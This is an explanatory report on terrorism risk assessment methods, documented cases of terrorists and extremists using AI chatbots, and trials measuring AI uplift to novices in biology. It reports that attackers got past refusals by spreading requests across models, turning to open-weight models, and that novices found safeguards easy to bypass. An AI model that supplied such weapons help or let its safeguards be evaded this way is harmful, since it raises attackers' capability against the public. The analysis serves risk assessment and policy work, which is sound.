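# Terrorism risk assessment and preparedness in frontier AI development and government policy

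## What is a terrorism risk assessment, and what does it need to contain?

A terrorism risk assessment estimates how likely terrorist attacks are, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do. Governments use these assessments to decide where to put guards, inspectors, vaccines and money. The methods come largely from engineers who studied accidents in nuclear reactors and chemical plants, and were applied to terrorism later. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished the first American national assessment of bioterrorism in 2006. The dispute that followed over its methods is relevant to any later assessment.

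In AI, companies as well as governments have a role in assessing risk. Developers of the most capable AI models publish policies on the dangerous abilities they test for, sorted mostly by kind of weapon or harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. Terrorism can fall under several of these categories. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, traces terrorist use of AI for recruitment and attack planning back to at least 2023, and argues that governments and developers in Western countries have little or no integrated assessment of it. He recommends more red teaming, in which testers act as an adversary would, and he founded a company that works with it. Whether he is right about the lack of assessment depends largely on what counts as one.

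### What counts as terrorism

Terrorism here means using or threatening violence against people or property to intimidate or coerce for a political, religious or ideological cause, though legal definitions differ. This purpose distinguishes terrorism from other violence, but it is often the hardest fact to establish, especially when the attacker is dead. Violent extremism is a broader term that covers both supporting and using violence for an ideological cause, including acts that no court has classed as terrorism. A lone actor is someone who plans and carries out an attack without direction from an organisation.

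Suppose a man drives a van into a town planning office, killing two people and himself. He belonged to no group. His phone holds an anti-government pamphlet, hundreds of angry messages about a refused building permit, and videos of earlier massacres. The attack is terrorism if he meant to coerce the authorities for a cause, but murder if he wanted revenge over the permit. A country with four undisputed terrorist attacks a year and two like this one would record either four or six. The higher total is 50% larger only because of how the ambiguous attacks are classified. Similarly, if the man had asked a chatbot for help, an AI developer counting terrorist misuse would record one case or none. Trends and comparisons between countries become unreliable when people classify such cases differently, so an assessment should state what it counts as terrorism.

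### Four kinds of work with similar names

A threat assessment is a judgement of who intends an attack and what they are able to do. In its risk lexicon, DHS (2010) distinguishes an adversary, who may intend harm without being capable of it, from a threat, which has both intent and capability. A risk assessment combines the threat assessment with estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do.

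A capability evaluation tests how well an AI model does tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory work. It is not a risk assessment, because it does not show who wants to use the model for terrorism or what else they would need. Preparedness means having people, plans, exercises, money and thresholds for action in place before an attack, to prevent it or limit its harm. How well prepared a government is does not depend only on the quality of its risk assessment, because it may fail to act on an excellent assessment or prepare well based on a poor one.

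Some of the confusion arises because professions use the word "assessment" differently. The National Research Council's *Appendix A Lexicon* notes that intelligence officers call the gathering of information "analysis" and the resulting judgement "assessment", while risk specialists use the two words the other way round. A document with "assessment" in its title may therefore contain a list of hostile groups, a set of probabilities, or a model's test scores.

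### The formula

FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives the formula in common use:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, write it in terms of probabilities:

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

P(A) is the threat, the probability that somebody attempts a particular attack in a given period. P(S | A) is the vulnerability, the probability that the attack succeeds if somebody attempts it. C is the consequence, the loss that a successful attack causes. To get the total risk, an analyst multiplies these three terms for each kind of attack and adds up the results.

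P(A) is the hardest of the three terms to estimate because it depends on the motives and means of people who hide both. Vulnerability is easier to estimate. DHS gives the example of an attack that guards fail to stop 10% of the time and security equipment fails to stop 30% of the time. If both have to fail, the attack succeeds in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of attempts. For consequence, deaths alone understate the harm, since the purpose of terrorism is to frighten people. DHS counts human, economic and psychological losses, as well as damage to an organisation's ability to do its work.

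The formula also shows how the four kinds of work are related. A threat assessment helps estimate P(A). A capability evaluation of an AI model helps estimate P(S | A) and C, but only for attackers who would use the model. Preparedness can lower all three by deterring attackers, stopping them or treating the injured.

### Attackers who adapt

DHS built its 2006 bioterrorism assessment on event trees, diagrams in which each branch stands for one step of an attack and carries a probability. Dozens of experts estimated those probabilities for 28 biological agents, including the chance that terrorists would pick a given target or agent, and computer models estimated the casualties. DHS then asked the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical and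 statistical mistakes, models much more detailed than the data could support, and a more basic problem with how DHS had treated terrorist behaviour.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by members of the review committee, explains that problem. The experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as they would to an earthquake or a reactor failure. But terrorists, unlike earthquakes, look for the weakest target, and look again after the defender has strengthened it. According to the draft report, which DHS (2008) quotes in its rebuttal, the probability that an adversary picks a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee proposed models that calculate which attack would best serve the terrorists' aims, given the defences they can see.

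The three terms can be multiplied even where they influence one another, because P(S | A) is a conditional probability, so long as all three describe the same situation. The mistake is to change one term and leave the others alone. In an example from DHS's lexicon, barriers go up around one of several neighbouring government buildings, and attackers turn to a building without them. Vulnerability falls at the first building and threat rises at the second, so the total risk may hardly change. Attackers can also wait, put in more resources or change their method. Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*, add that attackers may attack the defence itself or tolerate its effects. According to DHS's lexicon, attackers often lose nothing by adapting. In other cases they lose time, use up resources or risk exposure to the police, so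 a defence that only displaces an attack still has some value, though it can also push attackers towards something worse.

Attackers may respond to AI safeguards in the same way. Someone refused by one chatbot can try another, or download an open-weight model, which they can run and alter without the developer's supervision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026. Most of these are presumably of little use to an attacker, but a developer that measures only what its own model refuses will not know where refused users go next.

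### Why estimate at all?

DHS did not accept that its experts had ignored the adversary's intelligence. The intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had, it argued, already taken the terrorists' aims and decisions into account. It also objected that the committee's models assume an attacker who knows which choice will do the most damage, and that this turns risk assessment into planning for the worst case. What guides terrorists is the damage they expect, and in a biological attack they may expect wrongly. (An AI model that helped attackers compare their options would bring them closer to the committee's assumption.)

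Ezell and colleagues offer a more general defence. Experts find it very hard to estimate the absolute probability that a particular group will carry out a nuclear attack in the next ten years. They can more easily judge whether that group is more likely to use a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material, than an improvised nuclear device, because they can compare the technical difficulties. Spending decisions often require only rankings or ratios of this kind. To account for attackers adapting, Ezell and colleagues propose estimating probabilities for current defences, estimating them again when the defences change, and showing decision-makers both sets of figures, since nobody can be sure that the attackers have noticed the change.

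When analysts avoid numbers, people can understand the same words very differently. An American intelligence estimate of 1951 called a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind it, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but its readers in the State Department had understood something much lower. When Kent asked his fellow authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour down to 20 to 80.

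Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Bennett managed the DHS programme under review, and Parnell, who chaired the committee, had been presenting the committee's preferred decision model at conferences, according to DHS. Their exchange gives stronger grounds for rejecting fixed probabilities than for rejecting probabilities altogether. DHS reported that a simpler scoring method, run alongside the event trees, confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This offers some reassurance about the ranking, but two methods can produce similar results because they share the same wrong assumptions about the attacker. DHS later committed to including the committee's usable recommendations in its future biennial updates.

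### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A country faces ten attempted bombings a year, each of which would kill ten people if it succeeded. AI advice raises the success rate from 30% to 40%. The country also faces a small chance each year of a successful pandemic attack that would kill 100,000 people, and AI doubles that chance.

| Invented case | Expected deaths a year without AI | Expected deaths a year with AI | Added by AI |
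|---|---|---|---|
| Bombings: success rises from 30% to 40% | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Pandemic attack: yearly probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Pandemic attack, probabilities a tenth as large: 0.01% to 0.02% | 10 | 20 | 10 |

On the original figures, the pandemic attack matters far more, because AI adds 100 expected deaths a year from it and 10 from bombings. If the pandemic attack's probabilities were a tenth as large, bombings would overtake it in total expected deaths, with 40 a year against 20. AI would then add ten deaths a year from each, and if the probabilities were any smaller, it would add more from bombings.

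The pathogen, the AI model and the number of victims are the same in the last two rows. The result reverses only because the probability is one in a thousand in one row and one in ten thousand in the other. Historical records can't settle which is right, because bioterrorist attacks have been so rare, whereas police records would show the bombing figures within a few years. DHS's lexicon describes a method for working with such uncertainty called break-even analysis, which calculates how high a probability would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Here, the break-even probability is 10 ÷ 100,000, or one in ten thousand. Officials therefore need to judge only whether AI adds more or less than 0.01 percentage points a year to the probability of a pandemic attack, without agreeing on its exact effect.

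The National Research Council recommends the term "expected deaths" over the vaguer "expected risk", but expected deaths also need careful interpretation. If an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a yearly probability of 0.2%, the expected deaths are 200 a year. On average, though, 998 years out of 1,000 would have no deaths and the other two would have 100,000 each. A government may reasonably fear one such year more than the average suggests.

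### Frontier models and uplift

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer may have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Many of these policies set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For terrorism, the relevant measure is uplift, the improvement in an attacker's chance of success or in the harm done, compared with the same attacker without the AI model. In the invented example, the uplift to bombers is a ten percentage point increase in their chance of success. A model that answers dangerous questions correctly may provide hardly any uplift if the same person could have found the answers in a library, and CSIS notes that much of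 the relevant information is already online. CSIS says AI can organise that material faster and in a more personalised way, and it expects a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers. Heath cites research that treats AI as a "force multiplier" for terrorist groups. Both descriptions could fit the bombing row of the table, which is a good reason to ask for numerical estimates of uplift.

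A chatbot that encourages a hesitant person to attack raises P(A), the number of attempts, without making any attempt more competent. Uplift does not include this effect, so an assessment has to count it separately.

### A yardstick

The six questions below are this reference's own criteria and have no official standing. They apply equally to government reports and company safety frameworks.

1. Does the assessment exist in writing? Kent's colleagues had agreed on a phrase while holding opposite views of the odds, and an unwritten judgement gives outsiders even less to check.
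2. Does it name terrorist actors and their intent? A list of dangerous capabilities contains no estimate of who would use them, or for what.
3. Does it cover AI? A passing mention of the technology is not enough. The authors need to state whether AI changes the number of attempts, their success or the harm, and compared with what.
4. Does it estimate likelihood as well as harm? Ranges and rankings count. A figure of 100,000 deaths without a probability cannot be set against ten bombings a year.
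5. Do its authors repeat it on a schedule? Attackers respond to defences and developers release new models, so an estimate ages quickly. A presidential directive of 2004 required DHS to renew its bioterrorism assessment every two years.
6. Does a decision depend on it? Parnell and colleagues observe that a risk assessment has no direct effect on risk by itself. Somebody has to release money, add a safeguard or hold back a model because of what it found.

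## How have terrorists and violent extremists used AI so far?

Terrorists and violent extremists have asked AI chatbots for help with explosives, attack plans, captured weapons and, in one case, the software for a guided rocket. The evidence comes from police and court files, interviews with people who have left armed groups, and AI companies' investigations of their own users. It leaves little doubt that some attackers use AI, but risk assessors need to know whether AI has made attacks more frequent, deadlier or more likely to succeed, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

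### Counting plots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has compiled a dataset of plots involving generative AI. In ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova identified at least eleven such terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. They also analysed twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported, but gave no start date for these, so the extra plot may be an older one. Neither figure is a world total, and the region excludes the Indian, Nigerian and Yemeni cases described below.

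The count covers the use of AI to prepare violence and excludes people who only made or spread propaganda with it. It includes extremist plots as well as terrorist ones, so a teenager's planned school attack can qualify. It could include only plots in which somebody had disclosed the use of AI, and such disclosures can give very little detail. When police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, they alleged that he had used AI in "the potential planning" and gave no further details.

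A 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three female classmates in May 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists an allegation that ChatGPT aided the planning of a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused man has pleaded not guilty. The Montreal case ended in an arrest, whereas the Finnish attacker carried out his plan, so a count of plots does not show how many succeeded. The fact that an attack went ahead also does not show that the chatbot helped it succeed.

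The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports a larger count from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorist activity online. The organisation identified 30 cases of AI assistance to terrorist plots, with a combined death toll of more than 70. That toll may overstate the number of deaths AI caused, because some of the attacks might have killed people without it.

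Both counts will probably rise, and a rise would be hard to interpret. Police now have more reason to look for chatbot histories on suspects' devices. The public is also using chatbots more, and attackers are likely to do the same even if they gain nothing from it. As a hypothetical example, if 40% of people in the age group of most attackers used a chatbot to plan things, investigators should expect to find chatbot histories in about ten of 25 plots, even if the chatbots had no effect on any of them.

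### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

The most detailed evidence about an organisation's use of AI comes from north-east Nigeria. Boko Haram is a jihadist insurgency with two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which has kept its links with the Islamic State, and Jama'atu Ahlis Sunna Lidda'awati wal-Jihad (JAS). Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two factions in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, appeared in July 2026.

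A former ISWAP commander told her that his group used AI mainly to learn to use guns and make bombs, to improve surveillance of its own camps and of the enemy, and to turn ideas for attacks into workable plans. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, a Nigerian newspaper's review of the full study, adds logistics, dealing with faulty weapons and arming drones to these uses. The AI tools the interviewees named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

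They also said that foreign fighters from the Islamic State arrived in about 2023, trained selected commanders, and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions to several AI services. Both factions then set up dedicated AI units, they said. According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, fighters brought their questions to these units, which entered them into chatbots. If that is right, one account can serve many fighters, including some who have never used a chatbot, so an AI company that counted suspicious accounts would badly underestimate how many people were benefiting.

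In the best-known episode, a trench around a military base stopped an attack by fighters on motorcycles. A former commander said they had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and asked AI how to do the same. The Indian Express's *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle*, which carries a New York Times report, describes how mechanics then modified the motorcycles and riders practised until they could attack successfully. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot*. On this account, AI contributed to a successful attack after an earlier attempt had failed. But the idea came from a film, and few lone actors or small cells could lose eighteen men to make it work, as this group was willing to do.

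Another former ISWAP member said the group used to send 200 fighters on an attack and might lose 60 of them, but learned with the help of AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. A change like this is less dramatic than the motorcycle jump but could matter more, because it would apply to many attacks and leave more fighters alive for the next one.

Interviews like these are good evidence of who introduced a technology to an organisation, who had access to it and what they wanted from it. Outsiders had previously relied mostly on traces in online forums and Telegram groups. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but says it still took a lot of trust-building to get people to talk about AI.

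These accounts are poor evidence of how well the technology worked. Juelich cautions that her study records former members' perceptions and cannot determine whether AI measurably improved Boko Haram's operations. Premium Times found no forensic evidence or company records in the study linking the group to the AI services, and no indication that the companies had confirmed any use. Former fighters may exaggerate how advanced their group was, or tell a researcher what she seems to want to hear about AI. Several may be repeating the same story they heard in camp. One told Juelich that "we believe it knows everything", which is evidence of how much fighters trust chatbots, but not of whether the advice was good.

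### Three cases with written records

Court files and company logs can fill some of the gaps in the interviews, because they may include what someone actually asked an AI system. These records are also incomplete, as shown by a bombing in the United States, another in India and a weapons programme in Yemen.

On New Year's Day 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a serving US Army special forces soldier, was the only person killed. ASIS International reports that investigators' logs showed he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. With his training, he probably had other ways to find this information. ChatGPT may have saved him time, but the logs can't show what he already knew or whether he would have failed without it. Whether the explosion counts as terrorism depends on his motive.

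In November 2025, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20. Tech Against Terrorism describes the attack as an early, lethal example of AI being used as an operational assistant, and attributes the research to the "in-house engineer" of a cell aligned with al-Qaeda. India's National Investigation Agency alleged in a May 2026 charge sheet that the main accused, whom it connects with al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, turned to ChatGPT and YouTube for instructions on building a rocket and preparing the mixture for it, according to reports cited by CSIS.

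The Delhi bombing is strong evidence that a lethal cell used a chatbot, but weak evidence that the chatbot gave the cell the ability to kill. The charge sheet contains the prosecution's allegations, which a court has yet to test. Even if they are accurate, the passage that CSIS quotes is about a rocket, whereas a car bomb killed the people at the Red Fort. What the accused learned about rockets may have helped him with the car bomb, but the quoted passage does not establish that. The allegation also names YouTube alongside ChatGPT, so prosecutors would have to distinguish what he learned from each to show what AI added.

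**Yemen, December 2025 to August 2026.** Press reports that the Houthis built guided weapons with AI come from a single source, the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) published in September by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic described a weapons engineering cell in northern Yemen. Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* points out that Anthropic did not name the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the area. Journalists inferred the connection from the location and the details. The inference is reasonable, but Juelich repeats it as fact.

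According to The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026), a cell of Yemeni rebels worked on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to travel more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Instead of hiring software engineers, its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the work. Claude refused many but not all of their requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to governments and other companies, but by then the cell had built simulation software that it could keep using without Claude.

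Anthropic knows of no working weapon that resulted, so as far as anyone can tell, AI has not yet changed the outcome of an attack. It does seem to have changed who could attempt the work and how quickly they could recover from a failure. The failed test offers little reassurance because weapons programmes commonly fail several times before they succeed. The case is also hard to classify as terrorism. If the cell was Houthi, it belonged to a force with an estimated 350,000 troops that governs a capital city, and its project resembles a state's missile programme more than a terrorist plot. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six conventional-weapons cases in the report: three in China, two in Russia and this one.

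Anthropic had access to the conversations, which makes this record more direct than Juelich's interviews. But it selected its most notable and sophisticated cases, which it said were not typical. A company also sees only what happens on its own service, which may be only part of a project. Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University and co-author of the CSIS brief, told the New York Times that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" different AI systems.

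### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

The Islamic State's network appears to have spread AI skills through organised training. Its branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region, Islamic State Khorasan Province, has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda arm since 2023, according to CSIS. If Juelich's interviewees remember correctly, foreign trainers reached Nigeria at about the same time and taught combat uses as well as propaganda. Supporters outside any formal structure also help one another. El Mostrador's *¿Y si Al Qaeda usa la IA para organizar ataques terroristas?* (2026) reports that researchers at Moonshot, which works against online threats, saw Islamic State supporters on Telegram share prompts and links to chatbot conversations.

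Reports about al-Qaeda's network are more scattered. CSIS mentions an affiliated group that offered workshops on AI-made propaganda and a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits. El Mostrador reports that Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali, uses AI to modify drones. If the charge sheet is right, the Delhi suspect seems to have taught himself. None of these accounts describes trainers travelling between branches with laptops and subscriptions, as Islamic State trainers reportedly did.

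The evidence does not establish that al-Qaeda is behind in using AI. Juelich presents her study as the first field-based evidence of AI adoption by terrorist organisations, so presumably nobody has questioned al-Qaeda members in the same way, and the contrast may only reflect where a researcher had contacts. Former members of JAS, ISWAP's rival, also described a dedicated AI unit, so organised use evidently does not require close ties to the Islamic State.

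Chatbots may give lone actors some of the help they would otherwise get from other people. Rueben Dass, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, recalls the "virtual planners" who contacted people on social media from conflict zones and urged them to attack. He does not think chatbots have replaced these planners, but he sees chatbots taking on new roles in lone-actor attacks. A human planner could be arrested or killed, and his messages could lead the police to everyone he had contacted. An attacker who consults only a chatbot has no such accomplice, so the police lose a source of leads, although the AI company may hold a complete record of the conversation.

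### Does AI transform terrorism?

CSIS argues that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", mainly because of how terrorist groups behave. They lose people, money and secrecy when an attempt fails, so they prefer methods that already work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Experiments expose a group to surveillance and informers, and few members are skilled engineers. Many attacks also fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which a chatbot's advice does little to fix.

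Things other than knowledge often limit attackers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that groups which depend on local people for recruits and resources have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, and that those willing to attempt it still need materials and organisation. In *Boko Haram Is Boring and Deadly*, Alex Thurston, a specialist on the group, attributes the insurgency's endurance to manpower and the weakness of the Nigerian state, and points to everyday equipment such as motorbikes, light arms and captured munitions. Boko Haram had been fighting for some fourteen years before its members reportedly began to use chatbots, so AI cannot explain most of the violence.

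Terrorists' conservatism about technology is a convincing reason to doubt that they will adopt exotic weapons, but a less convincing reason to doubt that they will use chatbots. According to the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, whose theory Broekaert and Clarke describe in an essay on the Islamic State's use of AI, violent extremists tend to adopt new technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to conceal and commercially available. A chatbot subscription meets all four conditions. It also lets a cautious group keep using its guns, bombs and motorcycles, but more effectively, as Juelich's interviewees described.

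In Homeland Security News Wire's extract from her article, she concedes to the sceptics that the known cases fall short of mass-casualty attacks, but argues that many uses which look harmless individually can together make an organisation more effective, and can eventually give it new abilities. Former members told her that AI played an important role in learning to arm drones. One commander said that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI "gives you accuracy."

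To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an attack has four stages (planning, obtaining materials, building the device and carrying it out) and attackers get through each stage 70% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

| Invented case | Chance of passing each stage | Attacks that succeed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% at all four | 24% | |
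| AI helps with planning and building only | 77% at two, 70% at two | 29% | up by about a fifth |
| AI helps at every stage | 77% at all four | 35% | up by nearly half |

A small improvement at every stage of a plot raises the number of successful attacks by nearly half. If, as sceptics suppose, a chatbot can't help attackers obtain materials or keep their nerve, the increase is about a fifth, which would still be serious for a country with frequent attacks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many stages AI can improve, and for whom.

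How much AI helps probably depends on the attacker. Boko Haram already has explosives, captured weapons and experienced fighters, so missing knowledge may be what holds back a particular attack, and the group can use a good answer the same week. A teenager with a grievance and a chatbot lacks nearly everything else an attack requires. CSIS also notes that small improvements matter where lone actors already pose a significant risk, or where a capable group carries out large numbers of attacks. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, expects AI to improve existing methods more than it produces new kinds of attack, but thinks that this alone could make groups much more dangerous.

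On present evidence, the sceptics are right that nobody has measured an increase in terrorists' capability, and CSIS's word "cumulative" describes the known cases well. But a cumulative effect can be large, and hardly anyone has been in a position to measure it, so the lack of a measurement is only weak evidence that the effect is small.

### What evidence would settle it

To tell whether AI makes plots by lone actors and small cells more likely to succeed, researchers would need to compare success rates with and without AI among people with similar weapons and training. They would have to count every comparable plot, including failures. A dozen plots in each group would be too few, because chance could easily explain a difference between four successes without AI and six with it. Complete chat logs would help sooner if investigators also established what the attacker knew beforehand, what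 he did with each answer, and whether he gave up or went elsewhere after a refusal.

Boko Haram offers a better test, because it attacks often and its former members have made claims that researchers could check. If ISWAP learned from AI to send 20 fighters where it once sent 200, its raiding parties should have become smaller after 2023, and its losses per raid should have fallen. Researchers could check this against military reports and independent records of attacks. They would also need to know when each unit gained access to AI, since drones or changes in the Nigerian army could have produced the same pattern. It would support Juelich if units with early access improved before the others, while the sceptics would have the better explanation if all units improved together. The AI companies could also search their records for accounts that match the dates and places in Juelich's interviews.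 She has called for similar studies of other Islamic State affiliates, al-Qaeda-linked groups and non-jihadist armed organisations.

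## How does AI change the risk of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive attacks?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons dominate the debate about AI and terrorism because one successful attack could kill more people than many years of bombings. Terrorists have rarely managed to use them, partly because the work takes skills that few people have. If AI models can teach those skills, the rarity of past attacks becomes a poor guide to future risk. Researchers have started to test this, mostly for biology, and have found that AI helps novices a great deal with problems on a computer, but much less, if at all, with laboratory work.

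### A short and mostly unsuccessful history

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI policy institute GovAI, cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. People acting alone succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts, and those seeking a biological agent succeeded in 26 of 130. The true success rates are probably lower, because the database omits failures that nobody noticed. Most people who obtained a weapon still had to work out how to use it. For comparison, the Global Terrorism Database lists about 21,500 attacks of all kinds in Europe alone.

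Few of these weapons have killed anyone. Anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies points out in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that nobody has yet carried out a radiological or nuclear terrorist attack. No terrorist has caused an epidemic either, partly because they lack the skill and partly because few have wanted to. CSIS notes that most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in biological weapons that would kill on a mass scale. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person and so are less likely to kill the groups' own supporters.

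Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a fortune of between $500 million and $2 billion, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, according to figures that Righetti collected. South Africa's government spent an estimated $30 million on its biological weapons programme and Iraq's about $80 million. Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000. Aum tried several times to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin but failed, plausibly because its members could not keep their equipment sterile. Its attempts to spray the toxin also failed. It then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed far fewer people than the truck bomb in Oklahoma City a month later, which killed 168.

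Sceptics reasonably cite Aum Shinrikyo to show that money and educated recruits do not make up for missing practical skill. It is unclear how much AI would have helped the cult, because the record fits two explanations of its failure. If it mainly needed someone to explain why its bacterial cultures kept failing, a good AI model might have made a difference. Advice would have done less if its members were careless or too hurried to practise.

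### Where in an attack could AI help?

An attacker has to get through roughly five stages, and a language model could contribute something different at each.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | What a language model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A wish to kill on this scale, and the patience to persist | Encouragement, or a belief that the plan is feasible |
| Knowledge | A choice of weapon and an understanding of how to make it | Explanations, and a quick route through scattered publications |
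| Materials | Dangerous substances or organisms, equipment, money, somewhere to work | Planning advice, but no materials |
| Production | Practised hands, and a way to find out what went wrong | Teaching and troubleshooting |
| Delivery | A way to reach the victims without arrest or accident | Planning advice, but little help with nerves or bad luck |

The biosecurity experts Righetti interviewed did not think any one stage blocks every attempt. Many described the barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. If they are right, help at several stages would compound, as in the earlier example of a four-stage attack.

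Patience matters more than the table suggests. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, only about a third would persist for three months and 8% for a year, with easier ways to kill available to them the whole time. An AI model that helped only the most persistent would therefore add little risk, because most novices would have given up before its help mattered.

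The Federation of American Scientists (2026) convened a meeting of experts, where several participants worried that general-purpose chatbots would give more people the knowledge to attempt misuse. Others were more concerned that specialised biological design tools might let an already sophisticated scientist do something worse than anyone can do now. The trials that follow cover only chatbots and novices.

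### What the uplift trials found

An uplift trial gives AI to one group, withholds it from another and compares what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests to the public versions, were off, so the trial measured what people could learn from the models without that restriction.

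Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they had to produce does not cause disease. They received no instructions and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main result was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

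That difference could easily be due to chance, but nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Growing cells depends on sterile technique, which Aum's scientists seem to have lacked.

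Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimates that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI hinders novices, to 2.62. The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large effect from the AI models tested unlikely.

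The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

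The effect was much larger on tasks that people do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, the study had only 57 participants, and only ten of them did the written and multiple-choice problems.

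AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. If users' lack of skill is limiting the results, novices may gain more from AI as they get better at using it, or as the models come to require less skill. Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier use brought more success at growing cells, which suggests that practice with chatbots would have to make people better at using them, since using them more would not be enough.

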